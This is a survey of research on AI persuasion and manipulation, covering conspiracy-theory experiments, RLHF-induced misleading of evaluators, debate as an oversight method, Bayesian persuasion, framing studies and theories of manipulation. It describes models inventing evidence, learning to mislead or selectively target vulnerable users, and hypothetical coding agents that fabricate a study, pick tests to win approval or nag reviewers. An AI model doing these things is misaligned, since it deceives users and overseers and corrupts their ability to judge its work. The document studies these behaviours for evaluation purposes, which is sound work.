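The persuader's willingness to mislead mattered even more in experiments on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so participants who came to believe a theory less nearly always became more accurate.

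The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. In the second study, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, the rise was 11.9 points and the fall was 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either study.

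Equal shifts in belief do not have equal effects on accuracy, though. For someone who starts with a credence of 0.55 in a false theory, a rise of 13.6 points increases the squared penalty by about 0.17, while a fall of 12.1 points reduces it by only 0.12. But large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

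People did not seem to notice when the model was misleading them. In the first study, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. But when a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started.

In a third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against the theories, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it did not try to, and often argued against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. Even when it did as instructed, it was much less persuasive than before, although it could still mislead people by presenting true facts selectively.

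The fourth study compared newer models, all with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception, arguing against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The truth had a very large advantage with this model because the model refused to mislead, not because listeners were any better at spotting falsehoods.

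This study also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people who would publish a supportive post by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favor had much less effect on posts, even when they came from models that had substantially changed people's private beliefs. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, so a truth advantage could appear in evaluators' public verdicts even when there is none in their private beliefs. But the posts were hypothetical, and an evaluator's approval may not carry the same risk of embarrassment as a public post.

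Accuracy is harder to score when the facts are still coming out. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run shortly after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking to an AI model that argued against their theory lowered their belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on advising caution. That may well have improved people's judgment, but the experiments measured how far belief fell, and there was no settled account of the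 events to show how far it should have fallen.

Political opinions often have no right answer, but the claims people use to support them can be true or false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers used an AI model to check 466,769 of the claims the 19 models made, and professional fact-checkers validated its ratings on a sample.

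Models were most persuasive when told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. This instruction made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible, but also less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, a model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16% inaccurate.

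The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. Across the whole experiment, persuasion increased with the number of claims, but the number of inaccurate claims made no detectable difference once the total was taken into account. The inaccuracy looks like a side effect of making many claims quickly. Training a model to persuade could therefore make it less accurate even if the developer never rewards false claims.

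### One adviser or two opponents

If people cannot reliably tell true arguments from false ones, a second AI might help by pointing out the first one's mistakes. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers to a judge. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that is right half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an early success for debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, and a program checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine.

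| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the persuaders more convincing, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the best. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts. The same improvement could therefore pass or fail the accuracy test depending on whether the persuader had an opponent.

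The models in that study, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, are long out of date, and the setup favored the honest debater. The judge could trust that quotations were real, and the honest debater could quote the passage that refuted the opponent. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest debater could make up a different story if quotations weren't verified.

Debate has also helped people who start with strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

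In the consultancy sessions, judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% despite a large truth advantage. When the consultant disagreed with the judge, 74.7% of judges who had started out wrong switched to the correct answer, and 50.7% of those who had started out right switched to the wrong one. But judges had started out right in 140 of these sessions and wrong in only 83, so the consultant corrected 62 wrong judgments and reversed 71 correct ones.

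*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and 507 people served as judges across the study's setups. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

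The judges' accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half held a mistaken view of the topic. A debate that left everyone confused would have raised accuracy to about 50%, so only the few points gained above 50% are evidence that the judges learned to recognize the truth. Combining several judges' verdicts, and giving more weight to the more confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

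Results for AI judges were less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false background belief about the topic, debate reduced its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%.

When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts in panels of seven, judges in the minority switched sides more often if they had been right (16.5% of the time) than if they had been wrong (8.6%). In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and minority judges switched 11.1% of the time if they had been right and 27.8% if they had been wrong. Developers who replace human evaluators with AI models therefore cannot assume that debate will help the models as it helps people, and several copies of one model may be a poor substitute for several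 different judges.

Most of these experiments make the AI wrong half the time, whereas real systems are usually right and the people evaluating them know it. In the first study of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told them it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall benefit, but it improved accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

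In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either did alone, and concluded that the participants' own knowledge probably explained some of the success. That knowledge will give people less of an advantage as models' knowledge grows, and the version of GPT-4 in these studies was far weaker than current models.

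### Training on approval

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI misled people because researchers had told it to. A model might also learn to mislead people from training that rewards it for human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems.

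After training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Nobody had asked the models to deceive. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in people's judgment that an accuracy test would have shown.

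In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Both studies used models that are now outdated, and the second had no real users. Selective manipulation would be hard to detect with an average accuracy score. If a model lowers the squared penalty by 0.1 for 98 users and raises it by 0.5 for the other two, the average still improves by 0.088. To catch this, a developer would have to measure accuracy separately for the users who are easiest to mislead.

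## Truthful evidence chosen to steer the verdict

A persuader can steer an evaluator without saying anything false, as the agent with the card patch did when it left out the 24-hour limit. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, covers such omissions and "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing or selective emphasis.

Choosing truthful evidence to steer the verdict can still pass the accuracy test. An evaluator can become more accurate on average even while the person choosing the evidence gets far more favorable verdicts than the facts support.

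### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants only correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions. She convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty.

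The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict only the 30% who are guilty if an investigation settled every case. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, so an incriminating result raises the judge's credence in guilt to exactly one half, and she convicts all 60. She is indifferent at one half, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. A prosecutor who did not want to rely on that assumption could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people and lose very few convictions.

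The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning. Bayesian updating requires only that her credences after the investigation average out to her credence before it, and they do, since $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3$. She would have acquitted the 40 cleared defendants anyway, so clearing them loses the prosecutor no convictions, and it lets the investigation raise her credence in guilt in the other 60 cases.

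| Defendants (of 100) | Credence in guilt | Squared penalty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.49 → 0.25 | wrong → right |
| 40 innocent, cleared | 0.3 → 0 | 0.09 → 0 | right → right |
| 30 innocent, incriminated | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.09 → 0.25 | right → wrong |

The judge's average Brier penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.15, so the investigation passes the accuracy test when the test is applied to her credences. Her verdicts do not become more accurate. She gets 70 of 100 right by acquitting everyone and 70 right after the investigation, which corrects 30 wrongful acquittals but causes 30 wrongful convictions. This is consistent with Good's theorem, under which free evidence cannot lower her expected utility but need not raise it.

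The informed-judgment test gives the same results, because full information would settle every case. On average, the judge's credences move closer to those of a fully informed judge, but their verdicts agree in 70 cases both before and after the investigation. Her conviction rate rises from 0% to 60%, while a fully informed judge would convict 30%, so her rate goes from 30 points too low to 30 points too high. For each of the 30 innocent people she convicts, the investigation fails both tests, whether they are applied to her credence or to her verdict.

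Lauwers and Van Cayseele (2018), in *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?*, point out that these innocent people are harmed although the model leaves them out. They add that a judge more concerned about convicting the innocent might reach different outcomes. A stricter standard of proof forces the prosecutor to supply better evidence. If the judge convicted only at a credence of 0.9, for example, the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate just one in 21 innocent defendants. She would convict a third of all defendants and get about 97% of verdicts right.

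A coding agent that chooses which tests to run is in much the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose 30% of its patches are sound, and the reviewer approves a patch if she thinks it is at least two-thirds likely to be sound. If the agent chooses tests that every sound patch and 3 in 14 unsound ones pass, she will approve 45% of its patches, and a third of those will be unsound.

Training can make models better at choosing what to reveal. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built persuasion tasks from human debates, with language models as both persuaders and audience. Reinforcement learning made even a small Llama model much more persuasive, including to audience models it had not trained with. Forty-five people who reviewed transcripts found the audience model's changes of opinion broadly reasonable, but the study did not measure how well the models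 persuade people.

### Persuasion by interpretation

A persuader who has no control over the evidence can still influence how people interpret it. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study persuaders who offer a "model", an account of how the known data bear on the question. They assume that people adopt whichever model makes the data look most likely, given their prior beliefs.

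In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to estimate the chance that the sixth will succeed. Before seeing the record, the investor considers every success rate equally likely. The same rate actually applied to all five startups, which makes the estimate 57%. The persuader says that the entrepreneur has changed and only the last three startups count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The record has a probability of 1.7% under the true model and 8.3% under the persuader's, so the investor adopts the false one. The investor fails to allow for the fact that the persuader chose that model after seeing the record.

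Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in their *Online Appendix*, split the persuader's effect on the receiver into two parts. Let $V(m)$ be the receiver's payoff from acting on model $m$, with $d$ as the model the receiver would otherwise have used, $m_T$ as the true one and $m_P$ as the persuader's:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[V(m_T)-V(d)]}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[V(m_P)-V(m_T)]}_{\text{framing}}$$

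The information part is never negative, because on average people do at least as well with the true model as with any other. For the same reason, the framing part is never positive for the receiver. The proof assumes that the persuader could have persuaded the receiver to adopt the true model.

Suppose that without the persuader, the investor would have ignored the record and stayed at 50%. If the payoff is the negative squared error, the expected effects for two records are as follows.

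| Record | True model | Persuader's model | Information | Framing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures, then 3 successes | 57% | 80% | +0.005 | −0.052 | −0.047 |
| 1 failure, then 4 successes | 71% | 83% | +0.046 | −0.014 | +0.032 |

With the second record, the persuader passes both tests because the investor ends up closer to the estimate that the true model supports. But the persuader's account is still false, and the investor would have done better with the true one. The tests measure only the total, so they miss the accuracy lost to the false account, which the split shows.

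More data may not protect the receiver. Schwartzstein and Sunderam simulated sequences of coin flips in which a persuader could claim that only the most recent flips mattered. Longer sequences helped the persuader because they contained more favorable streaks to choose from. Also showing receivers the true model helped them when the real chance of heads was low, but made little difference when it was moderate or high.

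### Keeping the facts and changing the emphasis

Language models also change how they present evidence when they are given a goal. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favorable and three adverse. In one condition, the model wrote a neutral summary. In the other, it wrote on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to buy a financial product, but it had no instruction to mislead.

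Across 160 scenarios, the models included 99.6% of the adverse facts in neutral summaries and 98.5% when they had a goal. The order and wording of the facts changed more. The share of pairs in which the favorable fact came before the adverse one rose by about 11 percentage points. An AI judge rated the wording of each fact from −1 (against the institution's goal) to +1 (in favor), and the average rose by 0.20. A phrase such as "just $8,900" states a cost correctly but makes it sound small. Most models showed almost no distortion in the legal scenarios, and the largest effects were in media, workplace and finance.

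These scores describe the summaries but do not show how much readers' judgments would change. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants. This definition is close to the informed-judgment test, and measuring the gap would require finding out what readers conclude.

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) led AI agents to false conclusions using only individually true pieces of evidence. The average success rate was 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.6% for open-weight ones. The agents stood in for human users, so the rates for people could be quite different.

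In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) cite that work in arguing that a correct verdict leaves debaters a lot of freedom. A debater might correctly argue that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge was never asked to consider. The judge would reach the right verdict but also form a belief about who was to blame.

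Holland and colleagues analyze a form of debate in which one AI makes a series of probability claims and an opponent can dispute any of them. They show that a debater can bias each claim slightly, according to the answer to some hidden question, with almost no effect on its chance of winning. Over the rounds, these biases reveal more and more about the answer.

This theoretical result is about information, not false belief. In the model, the bias depends on the true answer to the hidden question, so a judge who noticed the pattern would learn something true. But the result shows that scoring only the verdict can miss much of what a debate conveys. If the judge's beliefs about maintenance matter, the developer has to score those too.

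As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues also propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent drift across many claims. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a bias a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single round, but it gives the judge more work.

### When accurate steps lead to polarization

A standard Bayesian cannot predict which way new evidence will move their credence. If they expected it to rise, they should have raised it already. Yet Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people can often predict how their opinions will shift, for example after they join a politically one-sided community. In *Rational Polarization*, he argues that such predictable shifts can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it is unclear. Some evidence is easier to recognize when it points one way than when it points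 the other. Each update can then be expected to improve a person's accuracy, even though a long series of updates predictably polarizes people.

In a simplified example, a reviewer looks for flaws in 100 patches, half of which have one, and starts with a credence of 0.5 that each is flawed. When a patch has a flaw, she recognizes it and becomes certain. When it has none, she cannot tell whether she has missed something she should have recognized, so her credence falls only to one third. Her squared error drops from 0.25 to 0 on the flawed patches and to 0.11 on the sound ones, so the search passes the accuracy test on every patch.

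But her average credence rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If she treats the patches as independent, her confidence that at least 60 of them are flawed rises from 3% to about 99%, though only 50 are. A colleague who searched for proofs that the patches were sound would become just as confident that at most 40 were flawed.

A standard Bayesian would object that if a flaw always provides decisive evidence, the absence of such evidence proves the patch is sound, so the reviewer's credence in a flaw should fall to 0. Dorst answers that rational people can be unsure what their evidence supports. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects this answer and defends the standard rule.

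This dispute is about whether the reviewer is rational. An agent that kept directing her attention to possible flaws could cause the same drift whether or not she is, so a developer should score her overall conclusion as well as each step.

The same evidence can also divide people because they interpret it differently. *Change My View*, by Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, gives the example of the US Senate's 2018 hearing on Christine Blasey Ford's allegation against Brett Kavanaugh. Before the hearing, 42% of the public were unsure. Days afterward, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. Freeborn and colleagues explain that people weigh testimony by background assumptions, such as which sources are reliable, and that perfectly rational people can differ on these.

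*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) suggests a limit on how far evidence can drive two people's beliefs apart. In one of its examples, evidence that is 90% likely to push two Bayesians apart widens the gap between their credences by only 0.05. Even so, the same true message may pass the accuracy test with some evaluators and fail it with others.

Persuaders may do well to work on those background assumptions first. Freeborn and colleagues analyzed 3,051 online debates and found that conceding a point was the best predictor of changing someone's mind. Replies that a language model labeled as using logic and evidence did slightly worse than others. The labels are rough, and the study does not show that concessions caused the changes.

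### Comparing a message with the best one available

Since a persuader can pass the accuracy test while holding back most of what would help, one repair is to ask how much better the evaluator could have done. If $M$ is the set of messages or investigations the persuader could have offered, the shortfall of the chosen one, $m$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(p_m,y)]-\min_{m'\in M}\mathbb{E}[L(p_{m'},y)],$$

where $p_m$ is the evaluator's credence after $m$. The prosecutor's shortfall is 0.15 if an investigation could have settled every case. If the best available was a forensic test that is right 90% of the time for guilty and innocent defendants alike, the lowest possible penalty is about 0.084 and the shortfall is 0.066. In that case, the prosecutor gave the judge about half of the accuracy she could have gained. With the forensic test, she would have convicted 34% of defendants and got 90% of verdicts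 right.

This comparison detects the steering that the accuracy test misses, but the developer has to decide what counts as available. An agent that never runs the most revealing test cannot share its result, so $M$ should include tests the agent could have run with reasonable effort. The best message also depends on the evaluator's time. A complete log contains the most information, but a reviewer with ten minutes may learn more from a good summary.

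Giannouris and colleagues' method is a practical substitute. It compares the message with what the same model writes when given no goal, so it will not reveal any slant that is also present in the model's neutral summaries.

### Requiring full disclosure

The prosecutor already has to report the full result but can still steer the verdict by choosing the investigation. A disclosure rule would have to cover that choice as well. With a coding agent, the simplest way to do this is to have the reviewer choose the tests, or have the developer set them before the agent writes any code.

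Disclosure also does little about framing. The models that Giannouris and colleagues tested would have passed almost any check for missing facts, and in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's simulations, extra data gave the persuader more material to use.

Punishing false statements has a drawback, because words are imprecise and a statement that is not literally true can sometimes convey the important point better than one that is. In the economic model in *Truth and Deception* (2026), a higher penalty for literal untruths makes the speaker less biased but leaves the listener with less precise beliefs. The Brier score penalizes both bias and imprecision, so the listener's accuracy could improve or worsen.

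### Adding an opposing persuader

An opponent who also gathers evidence can solve the problem completely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite a later result by Kamenica and Gentzkow that when prosecution and defense both design investigations, all the facts come out and the verdict is correct.

They reach a very different conclusion for lawyers who compete by interpreting evidence. A model that fits the data well makes the data look unsurprising, which gives people little reason to change their minds. If jurors are open to any interpretation, the side their prior beliefs favor can always win by explaining the evidence away, so the jurors reach the same verdict they would have reached without it.

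Such competition can be worse than having one biased persuader. Suppose an entrepreneur has had ten successes in a row, which under the true model makes the next one 92% likely. If the investor is open to any interpretation but also hears the true model, an optimistic persuader working alone can push the estimate to at most 95%. Two persuaders with opposite goals would leave it at 50%, the same as without the ten successes.

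The debate experiments suggest that this prediction is too pessimistic in practice, since human judges were usually more accurate when the debaters had opponents. Those judges could often rely on something besides the debaters' interpretations, such as verified quotations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also expect competition to neutralize only part of the evidence when people reject some interpretations as implausible.

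Their model poses a problem for judging messages purely by the accuracy they produce, because under competition the best way to give people correct beliefs may be to tell them something false. In the example with two failures and three successes, a false account that leads to the correct estimate of 57% can fit the data 29 times better than the true account. An optimistic persuader can raise the estimate to at most 76% against someone who uses that false account, but to 99% against someone who tells the truth. If $M$ includes false messages, the comparison with the best available message could therefore penalize an honest persuader for not lying. A developer can exclude those messages only by adding a process test.

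## Accurate beliefs produced by deception or pressure

A lie can make someone's beliefs more accurate. Suppose a reviewer has a credence of 0.6 that a short delay before each retry would reduce failed card payments, and this is true. The coding agent also believes it, but invents a study of 200 online shops to support it, and her credence rises to 0.9. Her Brier penalty falls from 0.16 to 0.01, so the lie passes the accuracy test.

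The lie can also pass the informed-judgment test. A fully informed reviewer would know the study was fake and ignore it, but she would also have all the real evidence about delays. If that evidence gave her a credence above 0.75, the lie moved the actual reviewer's credence closer to hers.

Pressure can also lead someone to a correct decision. If an agent asks for approval twenty times until the reviewer gives in, and the patch happens to be sound, her decision has changed from wrong to right.

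### The argument for a process test

The case against relying on the two tests alone has five steps:

1. Both tests depend only on the evaluator's judgments before and after the influence, and on the standard they are compared with.
2. A real study could have moved the reviewer from 0.6 to 0.9 in the same way.
3. So neither test can pass the real study and fail the invented one.
4. Citing the real study would have been legitimate, and inventing one was not.
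5. So passing these tests is not enough to make influence legitimate. The two cases differ in how the agent changed her mind, which is what a process test examines.

A defender of the accuracy test could reply that the lie also gave the reviewer a false belief, that the study exists. If her credence in the study's existence rose from 0.05 to 0.95, her penalty on that question rose by 0.90, six times what she gained on the question about delays. But a developer who fixes the list of questions in advance cannot include every study an agent might invent. A general question about whether the agent's evidence is genuine would catch the lie, but it already tests the process. It would also miss pressure such as nagging, which need not create any false belief.

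### What makes a process manipulative

Process tests usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition, under which one person rationally persuades another by intentionally changing their attitude only through giving them reasons that they recognize and act on. McKenna thinks the line is harder to draw than this definition suggests. For example, a video of a factory farm can give viewers reasons to object to the farm without stating any.

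Good reasons can also pressure people. In an example McKenna takes from George Tsai, a father bombards his daughter with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. Accepting them might be rational, but his insistence leaves her less room to think for herself. An agent that sent a reviewer forty sound arguments just before a deadline would raise the same concern.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential account in the first group. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become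 aware of. An invented study fits this definition if the reviewer could not easily check it. Nagging and guilt trips do not fit, because the target usually knows what is happening.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether an agent had manipulated a reviewer would then depend on how alert the reviewer was. Klenk proposes instead that manipulators aim to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons the person has for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but renamed it "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because manipulators often plan with great care.

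Persuasion can be manipulative even when the arguments are good, if the persuader doesn't care whether they reveal reasons. Klenk borrows an example from Moti Gorin of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects them to win votes. By the same reasoning, an AI agent rewarded only for approval during training would be manipulative even when its explanations were sound, because training would have selected them for winning approval. Klenk acknowledges that this could classify too many AI systems as manipulative, and suggests comparing the method a persuader chose with the one it would have chosen in order to reveal reasons.

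| What the agent does | Accuracy test | Manipulation as hidden influence? | Manipulation as indifference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a study, hard to check, for a true claim | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Openly nags the reviewer into approving a sound patch | Passes, if applied to her decision | No | Yes |
| Openly argues for a true claim from a real study, chosen only because it will win approval | Passes | No | Yes |
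| Honestly explains a real study whose finding is wrong | Fails | No | No |

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use definitions that depend less on a persuader's state of mind. They call an AI output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behavior by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade their decision-making. They call it rationally persuasive if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

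Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, but allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". The quoted condition resembles an informed-judgment test applied to the method of persuasion instead of the conclusion. A reviewer who knew the study was fake would presumably object to it, even if she agreed that delays reduce failed payments.

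### Manipulative tactics and their effects

A developer can estimate a model's influence by counting its manipulative tactics only if those tactics reliably change minds. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured tactics and effects separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided money between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then either read one-sided cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them to one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

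An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions changed people's beliefs about the policies and their willingness to sign a petition more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the other experiments, however, the instructions led more people to strengthen an existing view about the funds and more people to switch sides on the supplements.

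Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people were less likely to move toward the model's side in conversations that included them. People were more likely to do so when the model disparaged other groups or encouraged distrust of their environment. These are only correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would produce the same pattern.

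Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a model changes people's minds. The experiments also could not measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate, because they tracked movement toward an assigned side on questions that mostly had no right answer. None of the eight tactics covers invented evidence, so an agent that calmly cited a fake study could have received a perfect score.

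### Improving beliefs without consent

The argument for a process test assumes that improving the reviewer's accuracy does not excuse the method. Defenders of *epistemic paternalism* think it sometimes does. Goldman, the proponent of veritism, discussed in a 1991 paper how courts keep some true and relevant evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors may give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 book *Epistemic Paternalism* defends interfering with people's inquiries, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs.

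Withholding evidence can improve accuracy. Suppose a reviewer treats every failed test as near-proof of a fault, and an unreliable test fails on a patch that has a 75% chance of being sound given all the evidence. If she sees the result, her credence that the patch is sound falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and her expected squared error is 0.49. If the agent hides the result, her credence stays at 0.8 and her expected error is 0.19. But if the agent showed her the result and explained how often the test fails on sound patches, she could reach 0.75, which is slightly more accurate than 0.8. Paternalism is most plausible where such explanations do not work.

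*Epistemic nudging* means trying to improve people's beliefs by changing how they encounter a choice or question. McKenna discusses Neil Levy's argument that many nudges are evidence. When an employer enrolls staff in a pension plan by default, the default works as a recommendation, and following it is rational if the employer is trustworthy. A code review tool that put the files it rated riskiest at the top would nudge reviewers similarly, and the order would be good evidence if the ratings reflected the actual risk. McKenna accepts Levy's view of defaults but doubts that it covers every nudge. For example, an image of a fly in a urinal improves men's aim without giving them any reason to care where they aim.

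Nudges that convey real reasons could therefore pass a process test. But Klenk considers nudge designers manipulators if they choose whatever works without caring whether it reveals reasons to the people being nudged. Klenk leaves open whether such manipulation is wrong and suspects it is often permissible, as when parents steer young children.

None of this does much to defend the invented study. Courts can still apply their rules of evidence after announcing them, but a fake study stops working once the reviewer learns that the agent invents studies. Noggle also argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a benefit does not remove every objection to manipulation. Manipulating a friend to keep her from returning to an abusive partner may be right overall, but helping her honestly would have been better.

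### Judging the whole policy

Someone who holds that accuracy is the only standard can reply that it is a mistake to judge a message in isolation. Lies damage trust, so a policy of lying could make people's beliefs less accurate in the long run. Anthropic makes the related point in its constitution that, because Claude talks to so many people, it is in an "unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in Claude in others.

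McKenna uses this reply against the philosopher Stephen John, who argues that a climate scientist may be justified in giving a policymaker a falsely precise estimate if the policymaker would ignore a more honest one as too complex. McKenna points out that John himself considers suspicion of dishonesty a major cause of distrust in science. Misleading people for their own good could therefore leave fewer of them believing well-established findings.

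How well the reply works depends on the chance that the reviewer discovers the lie. Suppose she will read 100 more messages from the agent, each of which would reduce her squared error by 0.05, but will ignore them all if she discovers the lie. She would then miss a total reduction of 5, while the lie itself reduces her squared error by 0.15, so the lie improves her accuracy on average only if the chance of discovery is below 3%. An agent that lied only where nobody could check would therefore pass this test.

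Another problem with a policy of lying is that an invented study is just as convincing when the agent is wrong. Moving the reviewer from 0.6 to 0.9 on a false claim raises her penalty by 0.45, three times the reduction from the same move on a true one. The policy therefore makes her less accurate on average if the agent is right less than 75% of the time. An agent that has to find real evidence is more likely to discover its own mistakes, since good evidence for false claims is usually harder to find. Even so, an agent that was right 95% of the time would lower her penalty by an average of 0.12 per lie, ignoring any loss of trust.

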